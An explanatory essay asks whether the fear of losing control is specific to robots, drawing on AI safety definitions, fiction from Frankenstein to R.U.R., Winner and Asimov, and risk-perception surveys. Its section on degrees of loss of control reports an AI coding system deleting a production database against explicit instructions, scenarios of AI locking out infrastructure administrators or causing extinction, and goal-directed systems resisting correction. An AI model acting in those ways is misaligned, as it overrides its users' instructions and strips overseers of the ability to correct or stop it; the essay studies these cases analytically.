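# Is the Fear of Losing Control Specific to Robots, or Does It Apply to All Technology?

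## What the question asks, and what it means to control a technology

In discussions of technology, "loss of control" means that people can no longer direct something they have built, or get from it what they built it for. Most writing that now uses the phrase is about artificial intelligence (AI), where it usually describes a system that operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. People commonly picture such a system as a robot, a machine with a body that senses and acts in the physical world with some independence. But people have voiced much the same worry about nuclear power, engineered organisms and industrial society as a whole. The political theorist Langdon Winner used the term "autonomous technology" for all claims that technology is out of human control.

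The question of whether the fear of losing control is specific to robots has two parts. The first is whether robots are the only technology people fear will escape their control or dominate them. The second is whether robots are the only technology that can actually do so.

The fear of losing control of a technology and the actual loss of control do not always occur together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, traces the worry about AI back to founding figures of computing such as Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Turing cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Butler published it in 1872, when no machine could have pursued an aim of its own, so the fear existed well before anything that could justify it. Loss of control can also begin with a part that hardly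 anyone had feared, such as an airspeed sensor. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the fatal crash of Air France Flight 447, in which ice crystals obstructed the airspeed sensors, the readings became unreliable and the crew lost control of the aircraft.

### What it takes to be in control

Chin and colleagues complain that writers on AI argue at length about losing control without first defining it. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. This excludes faster-than-light travel, which is not attainable, winning the lottery without cheating, which is possible but which nobody can do reliably, and making the sun rise tomorrow, which will happen anyway. The definition is deliberately looser than an engineer's, because a teacher or a political party can be in control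 without regulating a physical variable.

It also separates whoever sets a goal from the system they use to reach it. Chin and colleagues write this as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes the value "yes" when system *s* can reliably deliver goal *g*. Someone controls *g* if they have at least one such system available. The notation adds little mathematically, but it makes clear that the answer can be "yes" for one goal and "no" for another, even when the second goal is a step towards the first. So asking whether "we" control a technology makes little sense until somebody has said who "we" are and which goal is at stake.

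Their running example is a delivery company that wants parcels to arrive on time at a reasonable cost, while each of its drivers wants to complete a route on schedule. Four conditions must hold for the company to be in control.

To control a technology, a person or organization must be able to set goals and change them. If bad weather closes a road, a trucking company can drop its plan to use that road and still meet its larger goal of delivering the goods by sending them another way. A company too deadlocked to change the plan would fail to deliver them. In the extreme case, a driver who has a severe heart attack at the wheel can no longer set any goals.

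It also needs a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The loop can fail at any of these steps during a single drive. Low sun can blind the driver, an exhausted driver may see an obstacle and fail to react, or the brakes may give out. The company runs its own, slower loop over its drivers. Most of its interventions are indirect, such as setting schedules and paying bonuses, and rely on the drivers to respond.

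Even a perfect loop is useless without enough capacity. Under the law of requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues take from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's 1956 work, a system needs a range of responses that matches the range of disturbances it will meet. If the company has three remedies for trouble on the road, and each works on only one kind of trouble, it cannot handle a fourth kind, however alert its managers are. "Variety" here includes strength, speed, reach and number, so a company that easily replaces one broken truck may be helpless when an earthquake stops most of the fleet at once. Control also depends on whether a system will use the capacity it has. In 2014 the Swiss air force flew only during business hours, so it had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours.

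Finally, the parts must have goals that fit the whole, though they need not share every goal. A driver's wish to learn the guitar in the evenings doesn't affect the company. But if the driver takes the truck over the state line and steals the load, the driver still controls the truck and the company doesn't. Milder conflicts are probably more common. If the company pays a bonus for each parcel "delivered", and counts a delivery whenever somebody scans the barcode at the right address, a driver can scan the parcel and keep it. This requirement is also in tension with the previous one, because discretion lets a driver cope with more kinds of trouble but also allows more ways of working against the company.

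None of the four requirements mentions a computer or a robot. Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for losing control has existed for a long time, and that AI far short of superhuman ability can add to it. Safety engineers reached a similar view by a different method. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies an established method of accident analysis, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), to AI. STAMP treats an organisation and its machines as one control structure, and an accident as the result of that structure moving outside its safety limits. This can happen even when every component works as its designers intended.

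The definition is extremely broad, however. The examples in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* include a chef and an assistant who both salt the same dish, and a married couple who drift apart. If these count as losses of control, then the danger is not specific to robots, but we learn little about robots from that. The four requirements are still useful as a list of things to check when something goes wrong, and the list works equally well for a truck, a reactor or a piece of software.

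### One phrase, many meanings

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a narrower definition of "loss of control" in the regulations and technical documents of older, safety-critical industries. They found that the term's meaning varies between industries and often within a single one.

| Sector | What "loss of control" can refer to |
|---|---|
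| Aviation and space | An aircraft leaves its intended flight path; a remote pilot cannot command a drone; a space station becomes uncontrollable after a collision with debris |
| Nuclear power | A chain reaction leads to an explosion, as at Chernobyl; an operator loses track of licensed radioactive material |
| Cars | The vehicle rotates away from the path that the driver intended |
| Computer security | Somebody gains unauthorised access to personal information |
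| Pharmaceuticals | Chronic or latent infections spread uncontrollably |
| Defence | An adversary takes over a nuclear or autonomous weapon; information goes missing |

In some of these cases a motion or a reaction runs away, and in others somebody has mislaid an object or a file. In all of them, the thing that escapes has no goal of its own. Defence comes closest to an exception, but there the adversary supplies the goal. Stix and colleagues note that these sectors have not yet meaningfully accounted for an AI system that itself drives the loss of control. That is a fairly strong hint that a real difference might lie in whether a machine has goals, regardless of whether it has a body.

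Definitions within AI vary almost as much. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which does not imply that the loss is permanent. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader and includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and the 2026 edition made the definition stricter, requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Under the loosest usage, a chatbot that bypasses one of its guardrails already counts as a loss of control. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could help detect loss-of-control events, called the term "poorly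 defined to date".

Writers also disagree about whether the AI has to do anything to cause a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active loss, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss, in which people come to rely on them so heavily that human control weakens. It concentrates on the active kind. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities, covers both and adds gradual change in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. On this gradual account, loss of control is a matter of degree and may not happen at any particular moment, whereas the older literature mostly treated it as a threshold that a system crosses.

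Stix and colleagues tried to bring order to this by working backwards from the scenarios that people actually describe. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions. Only 12 of these were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then ranked the 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and derived three degrees:

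- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. An AI coding system that wiped a company's production database, after explicit instructions to change nothing, belongs here. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, which is a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here, including one in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to pull the systems offline.
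- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper, partly because none of the 12 scenarios was that mild. This reason is not very convincing, since people who write scenarios about the future of AI seldom include harms as small as a deleted database. A second weakness is that the ranking uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. The two ratings can therefore never differ, and the chart has no place for a moderate harm that nobody can stop. Some of the oldest complaints about technology are about such harms. Still, the three degrees are useful outside AI. Chernobyl and most of the other worst industrial disasters, for example, would count as bounded.

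The choice of definition can decide the answer in advance, regardless of how the technologies behave. The official AI definitions include the words "AI system" or "model", which limits loss of control to AI by definition, while the definition of Chin and colleagues applies to technology in general.

### Losing the device and losing what it was for

Most of the AI definitions concern whether people can direct, correct or switch off the device. Chin and colleagues care more about whether people can still get what they want, such as a reliable supply of food. Losing control of a device often leads to losing what it provides, but it does not always. If a delivery driver skids off the road, the company can still deliver the parcels with another truck.

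The *Titanic* shows how a failure spreads from one level to the next. According to Chin and colleagues, the ship could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York, though late and cold. Well over half never did, but those who did kept control of their most important goal after losing control of nearly everything else.

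Humans can also lose control without any machine gaining it, even when every device does what its user wants. When people flood courts with AI-generated fake evidence, or research journals with fake submissions, the AI systems are still doing what their users want. But judges and editors face more material than they can check, which is a failure of requisite variety.

Barrett and colleagues report that some writers consider losing control over an AI a harm in itself, while the more common view treats it as a hazard that may or may not lead to harm. The common view seems the better guide for comparing technologies, since a broken thermostat is out of control but may only mildly inconvenience its owner. The distinction also helps describe what people fear. The robot of popular imagination escapes human control, whereas much of the complaint against industry as a whole is that the devices work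 and people still end up in circumstances they did not choose.

### Four questions for any mechanism

Definitions will not settle whether the danger is specific to robots, so we need to ask the same four questions about each way people lose control of a technology.

Brake failure and a thieving driver violate different requirements for control. Brake failure breaks the control loop at the point of intervention, while the thieving driver is a part of the system whose goals do not fit the whole. They need different remedies, because better brakes would not keep the driver from stealing.

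Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, accept that people could lose control of an AI that is merely unpredictable, but argue that a system which actively resists correction is much harder to recover from. A goal-directed machine can resist because it selects its actions by their expected effect on an outcome, and so adjusts when something blocks it. A thief fleeing the police, unlike a truck without brakes, will take another road if they close the first. Uuk and colleagues also point out that sufficient safety measures might still keep a misaligned system, one that pursues a goal its makers did not intend, under control.

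A driverless truck is a robot because it has both goals and a body. Software that plans a trucking company's routes might have goals but has no body, and a truck rolling downhill has a body but no goals, so neither is a robot. If the software can do as much damage as the driverless truck, then a body is not essential to the fear of losing control, and the fear is not specific to robots.

The strictest definitions of losing control of AI depend on whether anyone can regain control and what that would take, so it is relevant how people have regained control of other technologies. They have used replacement trucks, repairs, evacuations and changed incentives. This evidence is skewed, however, because every recorded recovery followed a failure that left someone able to recover, which a strict loss of control by definition would not do.

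## How the fear spread from made creatures to technology as a whole

One of the earliest discussions of tools that work by themselves shows no fear of them. In *Politics*, Aristotle described a slave as a living tool, which a household needs before it can use its lifeless ones. If the lifeless tools could do their own work, he wrote, so that a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre unguided, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". His examples were the mythical statues of Daedalus and the tripods of the smith-god Hephaestus, which walked into the assembly of the gods unaided. Although Aristotle didn't discuss losing control of such tools, he gave them the role of slaves, who can revolt.

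### Servants that fail to stop and servants that rebel

In two later stories the servant escapes control without wanting anything. In the Jewish legend of the golem of Prague, Rabbi Löw makes a servant from clay and animates it with a sacred word. In a common telling, he forgets to remove the word before the Sabbath, and the golem runs amok until he does. In Goethe's ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot remember the spell that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, but then two brooms fetch water, and the house floods until the sorcerer comes home.

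In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," the broom never disobeys, and the apprentice can see the water rising and knows what should happen next. He lacks only the word to stop the broom, and anyone who knows it can restore control.

The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) has wishes of its own. Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, analyzed the novel closely because he thought the films had replaced it in most people's minds. In the typical film, an assistant steals a criminal's brain by mistake, so a faulty part causes the disaster. In the novel, the creature is harmless when it wakes, and Victor Frankenstein runs out of the laboratory. The creature learns to speak by eavesdropping on a family and teaches itself to read. More than two years later, it meets its maker in the Alps and offers him terms: "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine towards you".

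Frankenstein agrees to build the creature a companion, provided the pair stay away from people. Halfway through, he fears that she "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation" and that the pair's descendants might endanger the whole human race. He tears her apart, and the creature takes revenge by killing Frankenstein's bride.

The creature in the novel has a will, and it escapes because its maker abandoned it. Winner thought the book was really about things "created but not in a context of sufficient care". Frankenstein's two objections are that an agreement with one artificial being does not bind the next, and that nobody can recall a creature that has already reproduced. Both are more exact than much of the later writing about robots.

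Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* replaced the single made creature with a workforce. The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a firm that sells artificial workers, and Čapek's word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. The literary scholar Roslynn Haynes examines the makers' motives in Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*. The elder Rossum discovers a substance that behaves like protoplasm, the living matter of cells, and wants to prove that God is no longer necessary. His nephew wants a product, so he simplifies the design and leaves out the emotions. The firm's manager looks forward to a world without work. The robots revolt and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare so he can rediscover the lost formula for making them.

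Winner reads Čapek's play as a slave rebellion, and the dialogue supports this reading. A robot tells the head of the factory, "You will work! You will build for us!" Aristotle imagined machines that would make slaves unnecessary, but Čapek's robots do the work of slaves and have the same grievance.

A servant with a will can resist being stopped. The broom does not resist, but Frankenstein's creature bargains and retaliates, and the robots organise. Neither the creature nor the robots are machines in the ordinary sense. Frankenstein steals his materials from graveyards, and Čapek's robots come out of vats of something like living tissue. Today we would probably class both as engineered organisms, so the fear was not confined to machinery even in the play that gave us the word "robot".

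### Asimov's complex and his scale of control

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the fear of mechanical men the "Frankenstein complex" and disapproved of it. From 1939 he wrote stories in which robots are friends and allies. Their makers build the Three Laws of Robotics into them, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Asimov reasoned that a robot is one more artifact, and people already build safeguards into artifacts, such as hilts on knives and safety valves on pressure cookers. The public in his stories is still suspicious, perhaps with reason, since his robots repeatedly outshine the humans and solve the problems for them, as Literary Hub notes.

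In "The Myth of the Machine", an essay written in January 1976, Asimov went beyond the complex, which alone would make the fear specific to robots, and placed robots on a much longer scale of machines. He reprinted the essay with a correction in *66 Essays on the Past, Present and Future* (Asimov, 1987). He begins with the physicist's definition of a machine as any device that transfers a force from one point to another and changes its strength or direction. A chipped pebble qualifies because it concentrates the push of the whole hand on one sharp edge, but hardly anyone calls a pebble a machine. People use the word more readily the further a device is from direct human guidance.

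A pebble stays in the user's hand, but nobody can guide a spear after throwing it. Fire cooks food and smelts ore, but it kills when it gets out of control. Asimov thought technology as a whole was moving towards devices that need less and less guidance, and he concluded: "As the human control decreases, the machine becomes frightening in exact proportion." People can also imagine where this trend leads, so they can fear a machine before it exists. This would explain how the ancient Greeks came to tell stories about golden mechanical women and a bronze warrior who guarded Crete.

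Asimov's "exact proportion" is a figure of speech, since he measured nothing, and his own examples only partly support it. The car fits well, because a driver controls it and Asimov could not imagine Americans giving it up, even though by his figures it killed fifty thousand of them a year. The fission bomb is a poor fit because it does not choose its own targets, yet more people demanded its abandonment than had ever demanded that of any earlier technology. Asimov notes that after 1945 people also became more willing to oppose biological weapons, supersonic airliners, genetic experiments on microorganisms, breeder reactors and spray cans. Spray cans have almost no independence. In these cases people seem to have feared how widely the harm could spread, and Asimov partly concedes this when he says that fear overwhelms love only once a machine threatens everybody.

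Asimov then treats the robot as a special case again. He thinks people's deepest fear is of irreversible change, above all of being replaced, as children replace their parents. In Greek myth, Kronos swallows his children to prevent this, but Zeus replaces him anyway. Asimov argues that the computer might supplant us, whereas nuclear bombs can only destroy us. He claims that stories about intelligent machines have just one basic plot, in which people create a machine to serve them and it ends up dominating them. His examples are the golem, the broom, Frankenstein's monster and the robots of *R.U.R.*

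The broom does not belong on that list, because it does not try to rule the house and could not run it. The golem is a doubtful case for the same reason. Still, Asimov's two ideas are worth separating. Fear of something that is hard to stop applies to fire as much as to robots, but fear of a successor makes sense only for something that could do what people do. That rules out fire and spears but does not require a body, and Asimov himself applies this second fear to the computer.

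### From the creature to the factory

During the nineteenth century, writers began to describe industry in the terms used for made creatures. In *Capital*, Karl Marx called machinery "a mechanical monster whose body fills whole factories", with the workers as its appendages. The image reflected his view that workers put their own life into what they produce, and that under capitalism the product then confronts them as a hostile power. Winner considers this the first coherent theory of autonomous technology.

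The American historian Henry Adams had a similar fear. In 1862 he wrote to his brother about humanity's future machines: "The engines he will have invented will be beyond his strength to control." At the Paris exposition of 1900, he found a symbol for such power in the forty-foot dynamos, and he later came to believe that the world's use of energy was accelerating by a law that no one could suspend. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, a single Machine that houses and feeds everyone takes the place of the made creature.

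The meaning of the word "technology" broadened in the same period. Earlier writers mostly spoke of machines, factories and crafts. Winner cites Webster's dictionary, which defined "technology" in 1909 as the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts and in 1961 as all the means that a people uses to provide itself with the objects of material culture. He thought even the later definition was too narrow for actual usage, and he distinguished four things that people had come to call technology: apparatus (physical devices), technique (skills and procedures), organisation (such as a factory or an army), and networks (which link people and apparatus over great distances).

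People could hardly fear technology as a whole when the word meant a branch of study. But the word's later, wider meaning may also have created some of the apparent agreement among writers, because one who complains about motorways and another who complains about bureaucracy can now both write that technology is out of control. Winner's term "autonomous technology" is just as broad, and he uses it as a clue to follow up, without claiming that technology has escaped human control.

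The label therefore fits a long and varied list of people. It includes Dickens, Thoreau, Mark Twain, Orwell and Kurt Vonnegut, and among Winner's near-contemporaries the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, the biologist René Dubos, the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the sociologist Jacques Ellul, from whose work Winner took the term. It also includes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejects the excuse but finds it revealing that audiences in Europe and America accepted it so willingly.

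Most of these people did not think that machines were alive. Winner sorts what they reported into three kinds of complaint, each of which contradicts a piece of common sense:

- People ought to understand what they themselves have made, yet specialised knowledge leaves nearly everyone helpless when something complicated breaks down.
- People ought to be in charge of what they have made, yet large systems such as weapons programmes and power networks seem to grow by their own momentum.
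- Tools ought to be neutral means to an end, yet a new technology often favours some ends and makes others impossible to pursue.

None of these complaints depends on a machine having a will, and only the one about momentum is about losing control of the device itself. A technology that nobody understands, or that favours one way of life over another, may still work exactly as designed.

### The master and the slave

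Winner begins his explanation of the fear by arguing that a thing being out of control interests us only if we expected to control it. Some peoples, he says, have lived well on the belief that nature would provide, but Western culture expects control. In politics, people argue about membership, participation and consent. When they turn to nature or machines, they drop these ideas and think of control only as a master's one-way command over a slave.

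Winner traces this habit from Aristotle to Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who promoted experimental science in the early seventeenth century. Bacon ranked three ambitions. He called the desire for power within one's own country vulgar, and said that extending the country's power over other people had more dignity but was no less greedy. The noblest was to extend humanity's power over the universe. Winner remarks that Bacon seems to assume an ambitious man has to subjugate something and that nature won't mind.

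Control modeled on slavery has slavery's weaknesses. Winner cites Hegel's account of a master who forces another person to serve him and so comes to depend on that servant. In Winner's version, people rely on machines to escape toil until they can no longer manage without them. This dependence grows even if every machine obeys. In *R.U.R.*, the robots revolt against their masters, but Winner thinks the growing dependence Hegel describes is closer to what writers on modern technology fear.

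This explains why so many writers imagined a revolt of servants, and why they found the prospect humiliating as well as dangerous, but it explains less well why the fear exists at all. People have always feared floods without thinking of rivers as slaves. Nor does losing control require having had absolute mastery. The delivery company in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* never commands its drivers as a master commands a slave, and it can still lose the parcels. If we gave up the ideal of mastery, we might feel less insulted by a disobedient machine, but we would still have to stop it.

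### Hatred of machines, or captivity to other people

Winner quotes two critics who thought the whole subject was a mistake. The political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines will develop a will and trade places with their makers. He thought it came only from fear and hatred of the machine, "amongst the stalest and most pervasive emotions of modern life", and that people who felt this way were blind to the good that technology could do.

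Kateb's objection describes the literature unfairly, since Winner himself calls the idea bizarre on its surface and treats the living machine mainly as a symbol. The objection also depends on a weak inference, because a fear can be both stale and correct. People have feared fire for as long as they have used it, and fire still burns houses down.

The stories and essays that Winner and Asimov collected show that the fear is older than robots and had extended to factories by the nineteenth century. They are almost no evidence about the danger, because an author decides how a story ends. Shelley and Čapek wrote about a century apart, surrounded by very different technology, yet both imagined a creation that destroys its makers, which nobody could have built at either time. Because the fear changed so little while machines changed so much, it is little evidence of what any machine can do. People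 can also be unafraid of a dangerous technology, as when they loved cars despite the deaths cars caused.

Seymour Melman, who wrote about the American arms industry in *Pentagon Capitalism*, made a different and more serious objection. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote. He disliked the idea of a "Frankenstein weapons system" because people who believe in one can only despair, whereas people who can identify the top decision-makers have somebody to oppose. Speer's excuse is a good example of what worried Melman. Marx would have agreed up to a point, since he insisted that the alien power over the worker must belong to another person, the capitalist.

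Winner says that both criticisms make a great deal of sense and that his approach is one-sided. He also admits that belief in autonomous technology has sometimes accompanied antimodern and even fascist philosophies. But he defends his method by arguing that ordinary political talk leaves out certain questions about technology, and that one way to raise them is to begin with the symptom in its most vivid form and work back to a diagnosis.

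That justifies writing the book, but it does not answer Melman. Winner offers a better answer in discussing later writers who keep Marx's analysis but drop his claim that capitalists are in control. These writers suggest that an elite may enjoy privileges without controlling the technology. The disagreement is then about whether replacing the elite would change the outcome. Melman is right to blame the current generals if new ones would buy far fewer weapons, but if any replacements would end up buying the same weapons, identifying the decision-makers does not solve the problem. The answer could well differ between technologies. Melman's rule also does not cover the sorcerer's apprentice, who is under nobody else's control but cannot stop the flood he started.

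Historians of technology have raised a further objection, that human preferences shape machines. Son illustrates it with the bicycle in an encyclopedia entry also called *Autonomous Technology*. In the nineteenth century the modern design competed with one that had a large front wheel, and the modern one became standard because people started to think of the bicycle as transport rather than sport. The usual reply is that Ellul and Winner are describing the movement of the whole technological system, not single devices. This reply protects the theory but makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against it. Son reports that Winner eventually settled on the weaker claim that technology is only "semiautonomous". On this view, technology drifts because people have neglected its political side, and they might be able to steer it if they paid attention.

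### One warning for three technologies

In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building with individual molecules) together in a *Wired* magazine essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reports that he feared all three could lead to destructive self-replication. He considered them more dangerous than the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons of the twentieth century because people could use them without a massive research facility. CreativePro's *Notes from the Epicenter* also identifies self-replication as the main problem he saw in all three.

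Joy's grouping includes both servants that rebel and servants that fail to stop. He was particularly worried about robots escaping human control, and a robot might one day have goals. But he was also worried about "grey goo", a hypothetical mass of molecular machines that has no goals and destroys the living world by making more of itself. It multiplies, as the apprentice's broom does after he chops it with an axe. Frankenstein had a similar fear about his creature's children. Joy made multiplication the centre of the warning, with the robot as one of three examples.

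He also included cases in which the technology does what its user wants, such as someone aiming nanotechnology at one region or one genetically distinct population. Those victims would be captives of other people, as Melman said. A single warning about "technology" can hide the difference between this kind of harm and a technology escaping control. The two problems need different precautions, because a reliable off switch, for instance, doesn't help if the attacker controls it.

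Joy's proposed remedy was relinquishment, an agreement not to develop certain technologies, perhaps enforced by inspections like those for biological weapons. The Register doubted that this was practical. Asimov would have been sceptical too. In 1976 he wrote that no culture had ever voluntarily given up an important technology because of its side-effects, and that people had always solved the resulting problems with more technology, such as chimneys to deal with smoke. In the reprint he admits that he had overlooked Japan, which adopted firearms and then abandoned them in the early modern period. But Japan had cut itself off from possible enemies, and its ruling samurai had a strong reason to keep guns away from peasants. After an American fleet forced the country to open, Japan quickly rearmed. Asimov's one example shows that a society can give up a technology, but it offers little encouragement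 for a world of competing states.

Joy's critics also doubted that the technologies would work as he feared. The Register took the poor record of artificial intelligence up to 2000 as a hint that no machine could ever exceed its inventor's intelligence, a guess that looks much weaker today. *The End of the World*, a web page by a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, refers readers to two 2001 articles, by Richard Smalley and George Whitesides, that give reasons why runaway molecular assemblers are unlikely. Those reasons concern whether such an assembler could be built and could copy itself, so their strength doesn't depend on *Frankenstein*.

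## What makes a technology feel uncontrollable

Novels and essays show what their authors feared, but authors are not a typical group. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied other people's fears by asking them to rate dozens of hazards on the same scales, an approach they call the psychometric paradigm. The shared scales let them compare a nuclear power station with a handgun or a ski slope.

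### How researchers measure dread

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, set the pattern. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and judged 30 activities and technologies, from food colouring to nuclear power. Participants estimated either the risk of each item or its benefit to society, and said whether its present level of risk was acceptable. Then they rated it on nine traits:

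- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether the harm comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- whether a person can control it
- how new it is
- whether it kills many people at once
- how much gut-level dread it causes
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

These ratings overlap. For example, people tend to say that a risk they did not choose is also one they cannot control. Factor analysis, a statistical method, looks for a few underlying dimensions that could account for such overlaps and scores every hazard on each one. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues found two dimensions. "Dread risk" combined catastrophe, certain death and gut-level dread. "Unknown risk" combined risks that were new, involuntary, delayed and poorly understood.

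Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of almost every scale. In 1987 Paul Slovic published a larger map of 81 hazards, and reactor accidents were again among the most dreaded. DNA technology stood out mainly as unknown and was dreaded somewhat more than average. By then the dread dimension included lack of control. Reactors and altered DNA have no goals, so people can find a technology alarming and uncontrollable without thinking it has goals.

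In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the original study with 75 Americans recruited online (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Participants ranked the risks in nearly the same order as people had 35 years earlier (the rankings correlated at 0.83, where 1 means an identical order). The table gives some of the new ratings. For risk, participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others relative to it, with no upper limit. The other scales run from 1 to 7.

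| Hazard | Perceived risk | Controllability | Dread | Kills many at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 4.92 | 4.36 | 4.04 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.19 | 5.28 | 5.97 |
| Smoking | 56 | 5.03 | 2.69 | 2.36 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 4.41 | 2.56 | 4.10 |
| Surgery | 45 | 2.71 | 4.58 | 2.28 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 2.68 | 4.49 | 6.00 |
| Spray cans | 23 | 4.68 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| X-rays | 20 | 3.52 | 2.49 | 2.01 |

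Of all 30 items, people rated nuclear power the least controllable, the newest and the most dreaded. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but they caused less than half as much dread.

Across the whole list, controllability and dread correlated at −0.70, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. This is decent support for Asimov's idea that machines become more frightening as human control decreases, though it falls well short of his "exact proportion". Controllability was much less closely related to perceived risk. People rated handguns the riskiest item on the list and smoking one of the riskiest, yet they rated both more controllable than average. They also didn't always want less of what they considered risky. On average, they found the current risk from handguns acceptable.

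Spray cans were an awkward case for Asimov, because people turned against them in the 1970s even though a spray can does nothing on its own. Participants in 1978 rated spray cans 1.26 points closer to the catastrophic end of the scale than participants in 2013 did. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the regulation of aerosols between those years may explain the change. Since the cans were no more independent in 1978, people may have turned against them because they believed the harm could reach far more people.

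Studies disagree on whether people fear a technology less when it is useful. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which compares what the public and AI experts think of AI, describes this as a consistent pattern across many technologies. The 1978 study found little sign of it, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found none. But those two studies had separate groups judge the risks and the benefits, which could hide a pattern in each person's own opinions.

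### Whose control people have in mind

The controllability scale measures whether somebody exposed to a hazard can avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". Airline passengers can do almost nothing about a crash, so commercial aviation scores low even though a trained crew is flying the aircraft. Surgery also scores low, presumably because the patient is unconscious. In both cases, somebody other than the person at risk is in control. When rating handguns, people may well have pictured the owner rather than the person the gun is aimed at.

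A technology can feel uncontrollable even when it works as its operator intends. Someone who walks past a security robot every day has no more say over it when it obeys its operator than when it doesn't. If that person rates the robot as uncontrollable, the rating could reflect fear of the machine or fear of the company that owns it, and the scale doesn't separate the two. Melman, who insisted that people are captives only of other people, would have said to worry about the company.

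Most people may not draw Melman's distinction. For *Suspicious of AI?* (2025), Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues wrote ten statements of the kind found in conspiracy theories about AI. Five accused humans, such as governments that use AI to monitor citizens, and five accused AI itself of secretly trying to control humanity. Among 300 respondents, those who agreed more with one set also tended to agree more with the other (a correlation of 0.78), so the researchers treated the two as a single belief.

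### Where AI falls on the same dimensions

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues report an April 2025 survey of 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, who rated seven digital hazards. Generative AI, which produces text and images, was the only one that scored high on both dread and unknown risk. Malware, phishing and identity theft were dreaded but familiar. DNA technology had also scored high on both measures in 1987.

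Yet when the researchers asked directly how risky each hazard was, respondents rated generative AI and browsing the internet as the two least risky. This may be partly because the dread score averaged five ratings, including how many people are exposed to the risk and whether they chose it. A technology that hundreds of millions of people use can score high on exposure even if it doesn't frighten them. The comparison is also narrow, since a stolen password is very different from a nuclear accident.

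Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, nuclear energy and vaccination. With so many hazards, the division into dread and unknown partly broke down. The main dimension was broad and correlated at 0.82 with how risky people thought something was. Some of the ratings for newness and poor understanding were tied to it at least as strongly as to the second dimension. *Public health crisis as a stress test*, which examined COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, found that lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension for half of those risks.

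A machine that acts by itself is usually also new, hard to understand and outside the control of the people near it. Ratings of these traits rise together, so it is difficult to learn from ratings alone why people fear AI.

### Experiments that change the autonomy

To isolate the effect of autonomy, researchers can vary only how independent a machine seems. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. The first group considered robots in general significantly more threatening, both to jobs, resources and safety and to human identity. They also had a more negative attitude to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. The perceived threat to jobs, resources and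 safety often linked autonomy to these attitudes more strongly than the perceived threat to identity did.

The experiment's description of the robots changed two things at once, their autonomy and their ability to refuse commands. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans its own route is autonomous, but it stops when its owner presses the button. Participants may therefore have been alarmed by the refusal rather than the autonomy. People would also be alarmed to hear that a car might not respond to its brakes, but that wouldn't show that they fear the car's independence.

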